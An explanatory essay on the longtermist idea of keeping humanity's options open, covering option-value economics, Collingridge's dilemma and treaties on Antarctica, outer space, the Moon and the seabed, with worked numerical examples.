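# Keeping humanity's options open: the longtermist case and the charge that it avoids present decisions

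## What it means to keep options open, and what critics say it avoids

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should matter greatly, or most, when deciding what to do now. Many longtermists also think nobody yet knows what a good far future would look like. They conclude that people today should mainly keep many futures possible and let wiser successors choose among them. Critics answer that some choices cannot wait, and that when people leave a question open, defaults and powerful actors usually settle it. The dispute bears on how governments should treat advanced artificial intelligence and who may own what lies beyond Earth.

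### An unsettled question: who owns what a miner digs up in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars every state from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body. Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* explains that the treaty has no detailed rules on who owns ice or metal once somebody has dug it out. Since 2015 American law has given US citizens rights over what they recover in space, but no claim to the ground it came from. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, take the same position, and 76 countries had signed them by October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* China and Russia have declined to sign, as The Space Review notes.

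States are still negotiating the matter at the United Nations. One proposed principle would state that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists it among the principles on which states had reached no common understanding. A newer draft followed in September 2026. Ünüvar (2026) writes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that this draft is also non-binding and open to revision, and that six meetings are planned before the responsible subcommittee sits again in April 2027.

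William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped develop longtermism, would rather postpone the large decisions. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he suggests delaying widespread extraction and settlement in space and restricting "offworld resource grabs" in the meantime. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so the first country or company to capture it could turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and the first division of them might last for a very long time. MacAskill thinks we currently lack the wisdom to say how space resources should be used, so he favours temporary commitments, which are binding rules that lapse on a set date or when a set condition is met,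 unless someone renews them.

Rae Smith-Cohn worries about what happens in the meantime. Several powers are hurrying to put nuclear reactors near the Moon's south pole. In the Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon*, published in November 2026, Smith-Cohn points out that whoever arrives first could draw a perimeter around a reactor and keep everyone else out. Smith-Cohn thinks the first arrivals will inevitably set precedents unless states agree on rules beforehand.

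The two positions are closer than they look. MacAskill wants a moratorium, which is a rule that somebody has to write, sign and enforce. Smith-Cohn worries about having no rule. "Settling nothing yet" can describe either situation, but only a moratorium that the capable states obey would keep the question open. Bleddyn Bowen, a professor of astropolitics at Durham University, told the New York Times that the lack of a rule is a grey area that everyone is content with for now, Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?* reports. Bowen says the stakes have been too low to force a solution because there has been no cheap way to extract anything. Presumably the contentment will end when extraction becomes profitable, which is also when the leading states have most to lose from an agreement.

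### The terms of the dispute

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) distinguish longtermism, the view that people should take particular care that the far future goes well, from strong longtermism, on which nothing about what people do now matters more than how it affects the far future. More precisely, strong longtermism claims that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future here begins about a century from now. They compare humanity to an imprudent teenager choosing what to study, for whom enjoyment over the next few years is not the most important thing about the choice.

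Much of the argument rests on the possible size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill estimate about 10<sup>14</sup> future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and 10<sup>36</sup> if a biological civilisation spreads across the Milky Way. Even a 0.01% chance of the second scenario adds 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total, far more than the Earthbound estimate. This is why longtermists are interested in space law now, when such interest can otherwise seem a century premature.

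An irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo, or that would be too difficult or expensive to undo in practice. Sending a probe to another galaxy at close to the speed of light is irreversible, because nothing launched much later will catch it. Granting a mining licence is reversible if a parliament can revoke it, though that may no longer be possible once the miner is richer than the parliament.

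Option value is the extra worth of being able to choose later, beyond the worth of any one choice made today. An undivided asteroid belt has some. People in a century could still share it out equally, auction it or leave it alone, and that freedom is worth something so long as they might learn a reason to choose differently from us. (Economists have worked on how to calculate it since 1964.)

Deep uncertainty means not knowing the probabilities, the possible outcomes or the right values well enough to calculate an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Roulette players don't face deep uncertainty, because they can calculate the odds even though they don't know where the ball will land. Lawmakers dealing with AI have no such odds to work from. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock describe them as deciding under extreme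 uncertainty about what the technology will be able to do, how severe its risks are and what benefits it may bring.

Lock-in is a state in which some value, institution or distribution of power becomes fixed for a very long time. MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the term is hard to define. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who call a feature of society locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run form before that moment and much less afterwards. By this definition, a society can be locked in even if its rulers could change course at any time, as long as they never will. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, the lasting influence of early events on which outcomes remain reachable. For example, suppose that either the United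 States or China comes to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. It could still matter enormously which country it was, even if that country's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

### Three aims that share a phrase

People who want to "keep options open" may want humanity to survive, want nobody to lock in its values or institutions yet, or want it to become better at choosing. A single policy often serves all three aims, but each can conflict with another.

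Humanity must survive to have any options. Longtermists speak of existential risk, a risk of extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which reducing that risk means establishing a permanent institution. In the example, small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone with engineered germs, and the chance that one of them does so this century is 1%. A strong world government would bring the chance down to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would reduce the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If the future is worth *V* when humanity survives without such a government, refusing to form one has an expected value of 0.99*V* and forming one has an expected value of 0.95*V*. Anyone who looks only at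 survival therefore picks the worse option. The figures are invented, and forming the government would be better if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

MacAskill's use of the phrase is closest to leaving values and institutions unfixed. He includes preventing autocracy and slowing an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast technical progress caused by AI that does AI research. Slowing it would give people and institutions time to understand what is happening and choose better. But one way to get that time is for a single country or coalition to build a lead large enough that it can stop and start. MacAskill admits that this carries a strong risk of leaving one extremely powerful entity in charge, so a plan meant to improve the decision may also determine who makes it. He prefers versions that divide power within the leading country, balance it within a coalition of democracies, or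 put the work under a fully global project.

The ability to choose well can also be a goal in its own right. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes building and widely deploying AI tools for fact-checking, forecasting, policy advice and coordination, so that people make the most crucial decisions as wisely as possible. This goal can conflict with survival. An AI adviser that can help any citizen judge a treaty may also be able to help a few of them make a weapon. A government that restricts access for safety will leave some people less able to take part in the choice it is protecting.

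### The argument and the charge of evasion

With the terms in place, the longtermist argument is short:

1. We are largely ignorant of what the best future would be.
2. Our successors may know more than we do, about values as well as facts.
3. Some steps that we could take cannot be undone.
4. We should therefore avoid those steps for now and leave the choice to our successors.

The first two premises draw on history. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as summarised by Stein in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, MacAskill argues that our moral views differ from those of past generations and that later generations will probably understand more than we do. The book's central image is molten glass, which people can shape only while it stays fluid. Stein notes that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, and that future people may come to regret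 them. Stein still regards openness as the most prudent way to respect those people's autonomy, but on this reading the argument is not neutral among values.

The "may" in the second premise matters because successors must be able to learn what is valuable and then care about it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an immortal dictator who finds out what is good and ignores it, or who deliberately avoids finding out. Leaving the choice to that successor gains nothing. Longtermists have therefore tried to describe conditions under which successors would choose well. These include the "long reflection", a period of safety for working out what is valuable, and "viatopia", MacAskill's name for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

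A sceptic could object to the third premise on the grounds that later generations have overturned most attempts to bind them. MacAskill replies in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that, until now, rulers have always died and have lacked precise control over their successors' values. A regime that had an AI system enforce its constitution could keep copies of the original system and check every later version against them. Nobody has yet shown that this is feasible, but if it is, the past is a poor guide to how long a decision can last.

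Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. Avoiding an irreversible step does little good if another actor takes it while one waits and the option is lost anyway (closure by others). Some options also expire on their own. Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), accepts that most people who think about these questions want to delay lasting agreements until they know more, but points to agreements that are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. For example, the United States and China might agree to share future resources while each still fears ending up with almost nothing, but once one of them has pulled ahead, it has little reason to sign.

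The charge of evasion is the objection that aiming to keep options open avoids choices that people must make now. Critics press it in four forms:

- Not deciding is itself a decision, in favour of whatever happens by default and whoever is best placed to profit from it.
- Safety itself needs irreversible choices, a point that some friends of reflection embrace: *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* suggests that there may be only a small window in which to lock in both security and good reflection.
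- The goal does not rank real policies, because almost any policy opens some options and closes others.
- People alive now pay for the delay, against the warning by the philosopher Karl Popper, which opens *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations".

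## The economics of waiting before an irreversible choice, from 1964

Whether waiting is prudent or evasive can partly be calculated. Economists studying parks, motorways and factories worked out much of the method between 1964 and 1994. Their results show when delay preserves a choice and when it loses it, at least for a single owner who can put numbers on the outcomes.

### From a park to a formula

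Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that private owners may close things that society should keep open. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell his main example. One person owns a park full of giant sequoias and charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the revenue doesn't cover the costs, the usual efficiency rule is to close the park. But some people who aren't visiting now would pay a little to be able to visit later, and Weisbrod counted them even if they would never end up going. The owner has no way to charge these people, so they benefit from the park staying open without paying for it, and that could justify a public subsidy.

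He expected this "option demand" to matter most where people buy something rarely and unpredictably, and where restarting production after a closure is very expensive. Other economists then debated whether he had found a new kind of value. Long called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer's surplus is the difference between what people would be willing to pay for a thing and what they do pay. Reiling and Anderson argued that if a canyon has option value, the electricity from a dam that would flood it may have some too. Critics of longtermism make a very similar objection to keeping options open.

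Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a different reason for waiting: people learn in the meantime. They called the resulting gain quasi-option value to distinguish it from the older idea of option value. Option value depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, whereas quasi-option value requires no dislike of risk and is never negative.

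In Fisher's simplest version of the model, somebody must decide in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent. In the first period nobody knows how much the land will later be worth, wild or developed, but everybody finds out at the start of the second. Developing now brings today's benefit from development plus its expected future benefit, since the land stays developed whatever people learn. Waiting brings today's benefit from wild land plus the later benefit of whichever use turns out to be better.

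Cost-benefit analysts used to skip the last step. They replaced the uncertain future benefits with their averages and chose the use with the higher average, as if no news would ever come. (Fisher admits to having done this too.) Write *W* for the later benefit of leaving the land wild, *D* for the later benefit of having developed it, and E for an expected value. The error is then

quasi-option value = E[max(*W*, *D*)] − max(E[*W*], E[*D*])

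The first term is the expected value of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the expected value of choosing beforehand, based on averages. The difference can't be negative, because a person who chooses later can always make the choice they would have made earlier. It is zero if no possible news would change the decision.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose the government waits. If the forest turns out to contain very valuable genetic information, preserving it is worth 320 and clearing it is worth 140. If it turns out to contain little, preserving it is worth only 60, while clearing it is still worth 140. The better choice depends on what the forest contains, so the government has a reason to find out.

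Claude Henry, a French economist, reached a similar result in the same year while studying a ring road around Paris that would have cut through public forests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, writes that Henry published in leading journals throughout the 1970s while also writing detailed case studies of environmental choices, and then turned mainly to policy.

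Twenty years later, Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied the same reasoning to firms. Their approach, real options theory, treats an opportunity to invest like a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 120 today. From next year it will sell for either 180 or 60, permanently and with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. An investor who builds today can expect receipts worth 1,320, for a profit of 320. An investor who waits a year will build only if the price has gone up, and can expect a profit worth 445 in today's money. The investor should therefore wait, even though building today easily passes the ordinary test of whether expected receipts exceed the cost.

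Dixit and Pindyck explain that building uses up the option to wait, and that a firm should count this loss as a cost of building. Fisher showed that their model is formally the same as the one about wild land. The option to postpone and what the owner will later learn are valuable only in combination.

### An example in numbers

Suppose an irreversible project will turn out to be worth 100 with probability 0.6 and −80 with probability 0.4. Waiting costs 10.

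| Choice | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−80) | 28 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 | 50 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then commit | 28 − 10 | 18 |
| Wait and learn the truth, unless others impose the bad outcome first, with probability *p* | (1 − *p*) × 60 + *p* × (−80) − 10 | 50 − 140*p* |

If the truth comes out, waiting gains 22. Fisher's formula gives 60 − 28 = 32, the value of the information before subtracting the cost of the delay. The OECD subtracts that cost and would call the 22 the quasi-option value. Adding either number to the 50 would be double counting, because the 50 already includes it. It is easy to make the same mistake about the far future by listing the good outcomes that an undivided solar system makes possible and then adding "option value" as another item.

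The whole gain from waiting comes from avoiding the bad project, which would have cost 0.4 × 80 = 32 on average. So waiting pays only if it costs less than 32 and the bad outcome is hard to undo. If the owner could unwind a failed project for a total loss of 20 instead of 80, committing now would be worth 52 and beat waiting. For this reason, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects of a step would fade by themselves and how far somebody could reverse them by trying.

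The case for waiting also depends on how likely the information is to arrive. If the chance that the truth comes out during the delay is *r*, waiting is worth 18 + 32*r*, which exceeds 28 once *r* is above about 31%. That threshold is fairly low, but time alone may not be enough to reach it. Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information would arrive whether or not anybody developed the land, an assumption Hanemann (1985) made explicit in *Quasi-Option Value*. But sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the release of genetically modified organisms and shows that the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the information. Similarly, studying an unmined asteroid for a century would teach people much less about how mining companies behave than about asteroids.

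Finally, the owner must still hold the choice when the news arrives. Each percentage point of *p*, the chance that others close off the choice first, lowers the value of waiting by 1.4, because they would both destroy an expected gain of 60 and impose a loss of 80. The value of waiting falls below 28 once *p* exceeds 22/140, or about 16%, so in this example a fairly small chance of closure by others is enough to reverse the advice. If there is also only an even chance of learning the truth, the limit drops to about 5%.

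A rival's threat is a reason to commit early only to the extent that doing so removes the threat. The 16% figure assumes that committing now would keep the others out, an assumption that people in a hurry tend to leave unstated. If the others would instead impose the bad outcome with probability *p* whatever the owner did, committing now is worth only 28 − 108*p*, and waiting stays better until *p* reaches about 69%.

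The size of quasi-option value in practice is not well established, and the OECD chapter found few estimates. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty about their value justified preserving more of them, but ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. In Iowa, researchers asked 158 people what they would pay to clean up a lake now if they could instead wait a year and learn more. Losing the chance to learn reduced what people would pay by an amount equal to more than 75% of their average total willingness to pay. These studies measure different things, and neither comes close to estimating the value of delaying space settlement.

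### When both choices are irreversible

In climate policy, both choices are hard to reverse, whereas in the earlier cases one choice kept every option open. Cutting emissions means spending money on power stations and machinery that a country can't get back if warming turns out to be mild. But if the country waits, it adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, where much of it stays for centuries. People who want to wait and people who want to act now can therefore both appeal to Arrow and Fisher.

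Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between emitting less today in case the damage proves permanent and investing less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the pollutant never goes away and people learn about the harm between the first and second periods. If all the money spent on cutting emissions can be recovered, the best level of early emissions is lower when people learn faster. If some of that money is a sunk cost, which can't be recovered, uncertainty can raise or lower the best level.

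*What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (Pindyck 2020) uses a numerical example to show what the choice between cutting emissions now and waiting depends on. A society can spend 6% of GDP on reducing emissions now, and can make the same choice again in 40 years. It emits 10 units of carbon dioxide per period without the spending and 2 units with it. Half of the first period's emissions disperse over the 40 years. The gas has a 50% chance of doing no harm and a 50% chance of doing serious harm. The society learns which by the second period, and will cut emissions then if the gas is harmful.

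In the bad case, damage costs 17% of GDP if the society does nothing at first and 8% if it acts at once. Since the bad case is only 50% likely, acting at once reduces the expected loss by about 4.5% of GDP. Early action costs 6%, so the society should wait. But that depends on how much carbon disperses. If none did, the saving from early action would be about 7.9% under Pindyck's damage formula, and the society should act at once. The two choices break even when roughly 70% of the early emissions are still in the air 40 years later. The rate at which the gas disperses can therefore determine which policy keeps the more valuable option open.

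Greater uncertainty can favour either waiting or acting. In Pindyck's 1998 model, the social cost of pollution drifts unpredictably, and a government can make a permanent, unrecoverable commitment to stop emissions. The more unpredictable the cost, the higher it should be before the government commits. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend and a volatility of 20% a year, the government should wait until the harm is twice what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. Saphores and Carr found that when uncertainty about the environment itself is large enough, the government should cut emissions immediately. These results differ partly because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Whether the original theorem extends to choices of degree, such as how much to emit, is also a matter of technical dispute. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the theorem holds more widely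 than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

Two other points in Pindyck's 2020 paper matter for anyone borrowing the argument for waiting. First, research doesn't always reduce uncertainty on schedule. Uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet rose between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although he expected real progress over the following two decades. Second, uncertainty can justify early action as a form of insurance, even if no one expects to learn more, because damage rises faster than temperature. In his illustration, a certain 2°C of warming costs 4% of GDP, while a 25% chance of 8°C, which is the same warming on average, costs 10% on average.

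Pindyck's answer to which of the two irreversibilities matters more for the climate is "We don't know." This is a serious problem for "keep options open" as a rule. The rule is good advice when only one of the available steps is permanent, but when both are, someone still has to estimate which loss would be larger and how quickly each option is disappearing, and the rule doesn't help with that. The same problem arises with bills to regulate AI, to which other writers have applied real options theory.

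Pindyck reports that in another of Kolstad's models, temporary cuts in emissions do better than permanent ones, which suggests a way around this problem. A temporary policy loses less if it turns out to be a mistake, and it limits the damage while people learn.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Economists usually assume that information arrives by itself and that the option stays unchanged until it does. New technologies tend to violate both assumptions. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the resulting "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in the economy and daily life that they can hardly change it.

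*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the second half of the dilemma by people's growing dependence on the technology. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and some acquire an interest in keeping it going. By the time regulators can tell which controls would be desirable, these groups can block them. The option to impose controls can disappear without a rival seizing anything, because it becomes more expensive each year as ordinary users and suppliers make reasonable plans.

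In the earlier example's terms, using the technology raises both the chance *r* of learning the truth and the cost of acting on it. There may be a time when people know enough and can still change course, but nothing guarantees it. If the harm takes 30 years to show and the industry takes 10 years to become indispensable, there is no such time.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He proposed that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer decisions they can reverse, correct and adapt, and should try to keep a mature technology controllable. He also looked for the causes of inflexibility, including competition, long lead times and scale. This advice differs from waiting. A town that lets one company run ten driverless buses for a year can still send them back, and it learns something it couldn't have learned by keeping them off the road.

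His remedy is weakest against an event that would rule out further trials, since nobody can test such an event on a small scale first. It also leaves open who should be in control. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reread his work with accountability and public engagement in mind. The question matters in practice because even when a manufacturer can switch off a technology at any time, its users and the people who live near it may have no control over it.

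### From one owner to many actors

Some of this applies almost unchanged to a civilisation. Delay is worthless if nothing people could learn would change what they do. It is more valuable before a permanent step than before a reversible one. People using ordinary expected-value reasoning will tend to act too soon if they treat a choice as now or never when they could wait.

The investment argument assumes a single owner who controls the timing, and humanity has no such owner. Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve trace the literature on irreversible investment to three premises: uncertainty, irreversibility and freedom to choose when to invest. A firm with an exclusive mining licence has that freedom. Humanity has it only if every actor able to take the step holds back. Suppose 18 states and companies could each impose the bad outcome, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so during the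 delay. Together they bring *p* to about 16.5%, just over the limit in the example.

An actor that sees a rival preparing to move also has less reason to wait, and its own preparations then give the rival less reason to wait. Both might end up hurrying even if they would prefer that everybody waited. The actors also have different payoffs. The factory owner loses money on a bad factory, and so wants to know beforehand whether it will be bad. But an outcome worth −80 to humanity may be worth a great deal to the company that brings it about, so better information won't necessarily stop the company.

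The investor who sees the widget price fall also decides whether to build. In a civilisation, the researchers who discover that a step would be disastrous may not be the people about to take it. If there is at most a 31% chance that those who know better will also be in charge, committing now is the better choice in the example, even when nobody else threatens to act.

The firm pays 10 to wait and later collects the gain itself. When a civilisation waits, people alive now make the sacrifice and people in the future get most of the gain. Weisbrod's park owner faced a smaller version of this problem, because people who valued the option of visiting later had no reason to pay for it at the gate. People who don't exist yet can't pay at all. A government can subsidise a park out of taxes, but it can't tax people in the twenty-fourth century to compensate people today for leaving the asteroid belt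 undivided.

The numbers are the hardest part of the framework to transfer. A firm can look up the price of widgets, but nobody has a price for a galaxy or an agreed probability that a given constitution for space would turn out badly. The OECD chapter argues that the framework stays relevant even without known probabilities, provided that waiting may reveal them. That is a large assumption for questions about what is valuable, and a separate literature covers choice without usable probabilities.

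The example is still useful for judging agreements, because it treats *p* as something people can change. At *p* = 30%, waiting is worth only 8 and committing now is worth 28, so it makes sense to commit. An agreement that reduced *p* to 10% would raise the value of waiting to 36, which is 8 more than committing, so it would be worth having if negotiating and enforcing it cost less than 8. A declaration that everybody should wait would leave *p* at 30% if it didn't change what people do, and anyone who did wait would give up 20.

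## Treaties that froze, postponed or settled a question, 1959 to 1994

Treaties have a mixed record of preventing premature steps. Between 1959 and 1994, states froze claims to Antarctica, barred national claims in space, promised to write rules for mining the Moon later, wrote rules for seabed mining long before anyone could do it, and built a satellite network on terms they intended to replace. The results depended heavily on what anyone could lawfully do while the question stayed open.

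### Antarctica: a freeze, then a ban

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlap. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Antarctic territorial claims* says that other countries recognise none of the claims, and that a few reserve the right to make their own. All seven claimants were among the twelve countries that signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (published by the United Nations) in Washington on 1 December 1959. It came into force on 23 June 1961.

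Article IV freezes the dispute in two ways. First, a state that signs the treaty does not give up or weaken its own claim, or take a position on any other state's. Second, nothing anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The first provision made the treaty easy to sign because no government had to concede anything. The second removed the incentive to hurry, because a government could no longer strengthen its claim by building another base.

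Other articles make the freeze easier to trust. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Under Article VII, each state with a vote can send observers to any part of the continent, or fly over it, at any time, and every party must tell the others about its expeditions and stations in advance. A state preparing to break the rules would therefore struggle to hide it. A country that joins later gets a vote only while it does substantial scientific research there, so the votes belong to the states most able to undermine the treaty. The treaty had 56 parties by 2023 (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023).

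The 1959 Antarctic Treaty doesn't mention minerals. States spent six years negotiating a separate convention, finalised in 1988, that would have permitted mining under careful regulation. It couldn't enter into force unless every claimant joined. Australia and France decided against it and pushed for a ban instead, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) recounts. On 4 October 1991 states signed the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), known as the Madrid Protocol, which came into force on 14 January 1998. Its Article 7 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

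This reversal is a fairly good real example of quasi-option value. States were about to permit an irreversible step, waited, and changed their minds. Because nobody had opened a mine, they lost little except the years spent negotiating. But it isn't clear that they discovered any new fact about Antarctic minerals. The Australian agency describes "a rapid change in thinking", which sounds more like a change in what governments or their voters valued. Longtermists hope for this kind of moral learning, but it is hard to say whether the later decision was wiser or merely different.

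The mining ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it ends in 2048, and the treaty's members adopted a resolution in 2016 to correct the misunderstanding. Article 25, reprinted in full in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, governs any change. The states with votes can amend the Protocol at any time if they all agree. From January 2048, any one of them can also demand a review conference, where an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had votes in 1991. To take effect, the amendment then needs ratification by three-quarters of the current voting states, including all 26 of the original ones. Even then, the ban stays until there is a binding system for deciding whether mining is allowed and on what conditions.

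A party can leave the Protocol only if a conference adopts an amendment that hasn't taken effect within three years. It may then give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. So a state that wanted to mine could hardly leave before 2053, and only after at least 20 of the original 26 had voted for some change. The drafters made the ban hard to remove without making it permanent. A single state can block an amendment, but the other parties may then leave.

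### The Outer Space Treaty: nobody's territory, anybody's ice?

Like the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, signed on 27 January 1967, closes off territorial claims. Article II, reprinted in the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The General Assembly had unanimously adopted almost the same sentence in a 1963 declaration. The rule was probably easier to accept because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could yet be sure of landing people on the Moon first. Fin Moorhouse thinks some bargains are possible only early on, while the parties share this kind of ignorance.

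No state has since claimed the Moon, so the treaty has kept the choice about territory open for nearly sixty years. It is less clear about resources, a word that appears in none of its seventeen articles. A company that wants to sell lunar ice can argue that digging it up is a use, and Article I makes space free for "exploration and use by all States". Its opponents can reply that Article II forbids appropriation by means of use. Later treaties used more precise wording. The Moon Agreement of 1979 refers to natural resources "in place", and *Part XI. The Area*, the seabed part of the Law of the Sea Convention, calls nodules "resources" while they lie on the seabed and "minerals" once recovered.

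In his essay for Forethought, William MacAskill notes another effect of the early drafting. The treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the others were an afterthought, although those in the solar system alone hold vastly more resources than the Moon.

The treaty also gives its parties fewer means of restraining one another than the Antarctic one does. They may visit each other's stations on the Moon, but only on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. A state that expects its activities to interfere harmfully with other states' must consult them first, but doesn't need their consent. Any party can leave on a year's notice. The treaty provides for no review conference, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. It also has no procedure for settling how Article II applies to ice and metal, so governments have set out their own interpretations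 in the American law of 2015 and the Artemis Accords. The first government whose company mines there will go a long way towards establishing what the treaty permits, even though the company won't own the ground.

### The Moon Agreement: a promise to decide later

Twelve years after the Outer Space Treaty, states tried to deal with lunar resources directly in the Moon Agreement, which opened for signature on 18 December 1979. It makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars anyone from owning the surface, the subsurface or the resources in place. Article 11(5) commits the parties to set up an international regime for exploiting those resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". Presumably the drafters saw little point in setting royalties and safety rules for an industry that did not yet exist.

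Of the five agreements, the Moon Agreement comes closest to the advice to wait until people know more. Article 11 requires parties to report any resources they find, and Article 18 provides for a review conference that would take new technology into account. The agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force and received them, but few states have joined since, and the United States, Russia and China are not parties. There is still no regime under the agreement to govern the use of lunar resources, although several countries now plan to extract lunar ice.

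The trigger is part of the problem, because nobody is responsible for announcing that exploitation is about to become feasible, and an announcement would set no deadline. Article 11 is also unclear on whether a company may mine before the regime exists. By the time feasibility is obvious, the states ready to mine will know who they are and how much they would lose under a generous sharing rule.

The agreement also postponed less than it seems to, because it left the details of the regime for later but already listed the purposes the regime must serve. One is equitable sharing of the benefits among all parties, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had contributed to exploration. A government that expected to be among the first miners could roughly foresee the outcome and had little to gain by signing. In terms of the earlier numerical example, the agreement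 lowered the chance of closure by others mainly among states that could not mine the Moon on their own, where that chance was already close to zero.

### The deep seabed: rules before an industry

States tried to settle the question of the seabed in advance. The conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention began in 1973 and concluded at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December 1982 (United Nations, 1982). Part XI of the Convention covers the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, where potato-sized nodules contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Part XI declares these resources the common heritage of mankind and puts them under a new body, the International Seabed Authority.

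*Development of Resources of the Area*, the section of Part XI that includes Article 151, set an annual ceiling on production for an interim period of up to 25 years. Officials would calculate the ceiling from the trend in nickel consumption. States also had to finance a mine for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run, and private miners had to share their technology. Negotiators wanted to spread the proceeds and to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

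They had expected an industry to appear soon, but none did. Industrialised countries objected to the rules, and many stayed out. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, acknowledged that commercial mining was not expected until the next century and that governments had turned towards markets. The United Nations' overview of the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* describes the fifteen rounds of informal talks that followed. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when the sixtieth ratification meant that the Convention would enter into force a year later, whether or not the industrialised countries had joined.

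On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the rewrite. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) never formally amends the Convention, but it prevails wherever the two conflict, and its annex lists what no longer applies:

- the duty to finance a mine for the Enterprise (section 2);
- the provisions for a review conference, which section 4 replaces with a power to review the system at any time;
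- the compulsory technology-transfer rules (section 5);
- the production ceiling and most of the rest of Article 151 (section 6).

Negotiators decided that new detailed rules on production limits, compensation for land-based producers and the financial terms of mining contracts were "neither necessary nor prudent". Instead, they wrote general principles to apply once mining was near, so states were again deferring questions that had been answered for twelve years.

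The seabed mining rules were written so early that negotiators misjudged the industry they were controlling, whereas Collingridge worried about controls that come too late. Writing the rules early also made the mistake easier to correct, because no miner had built a business on them. The common-heritage principle and the Authority survived, but the parts that rested on a forecast, such as the nickel formula, did not.

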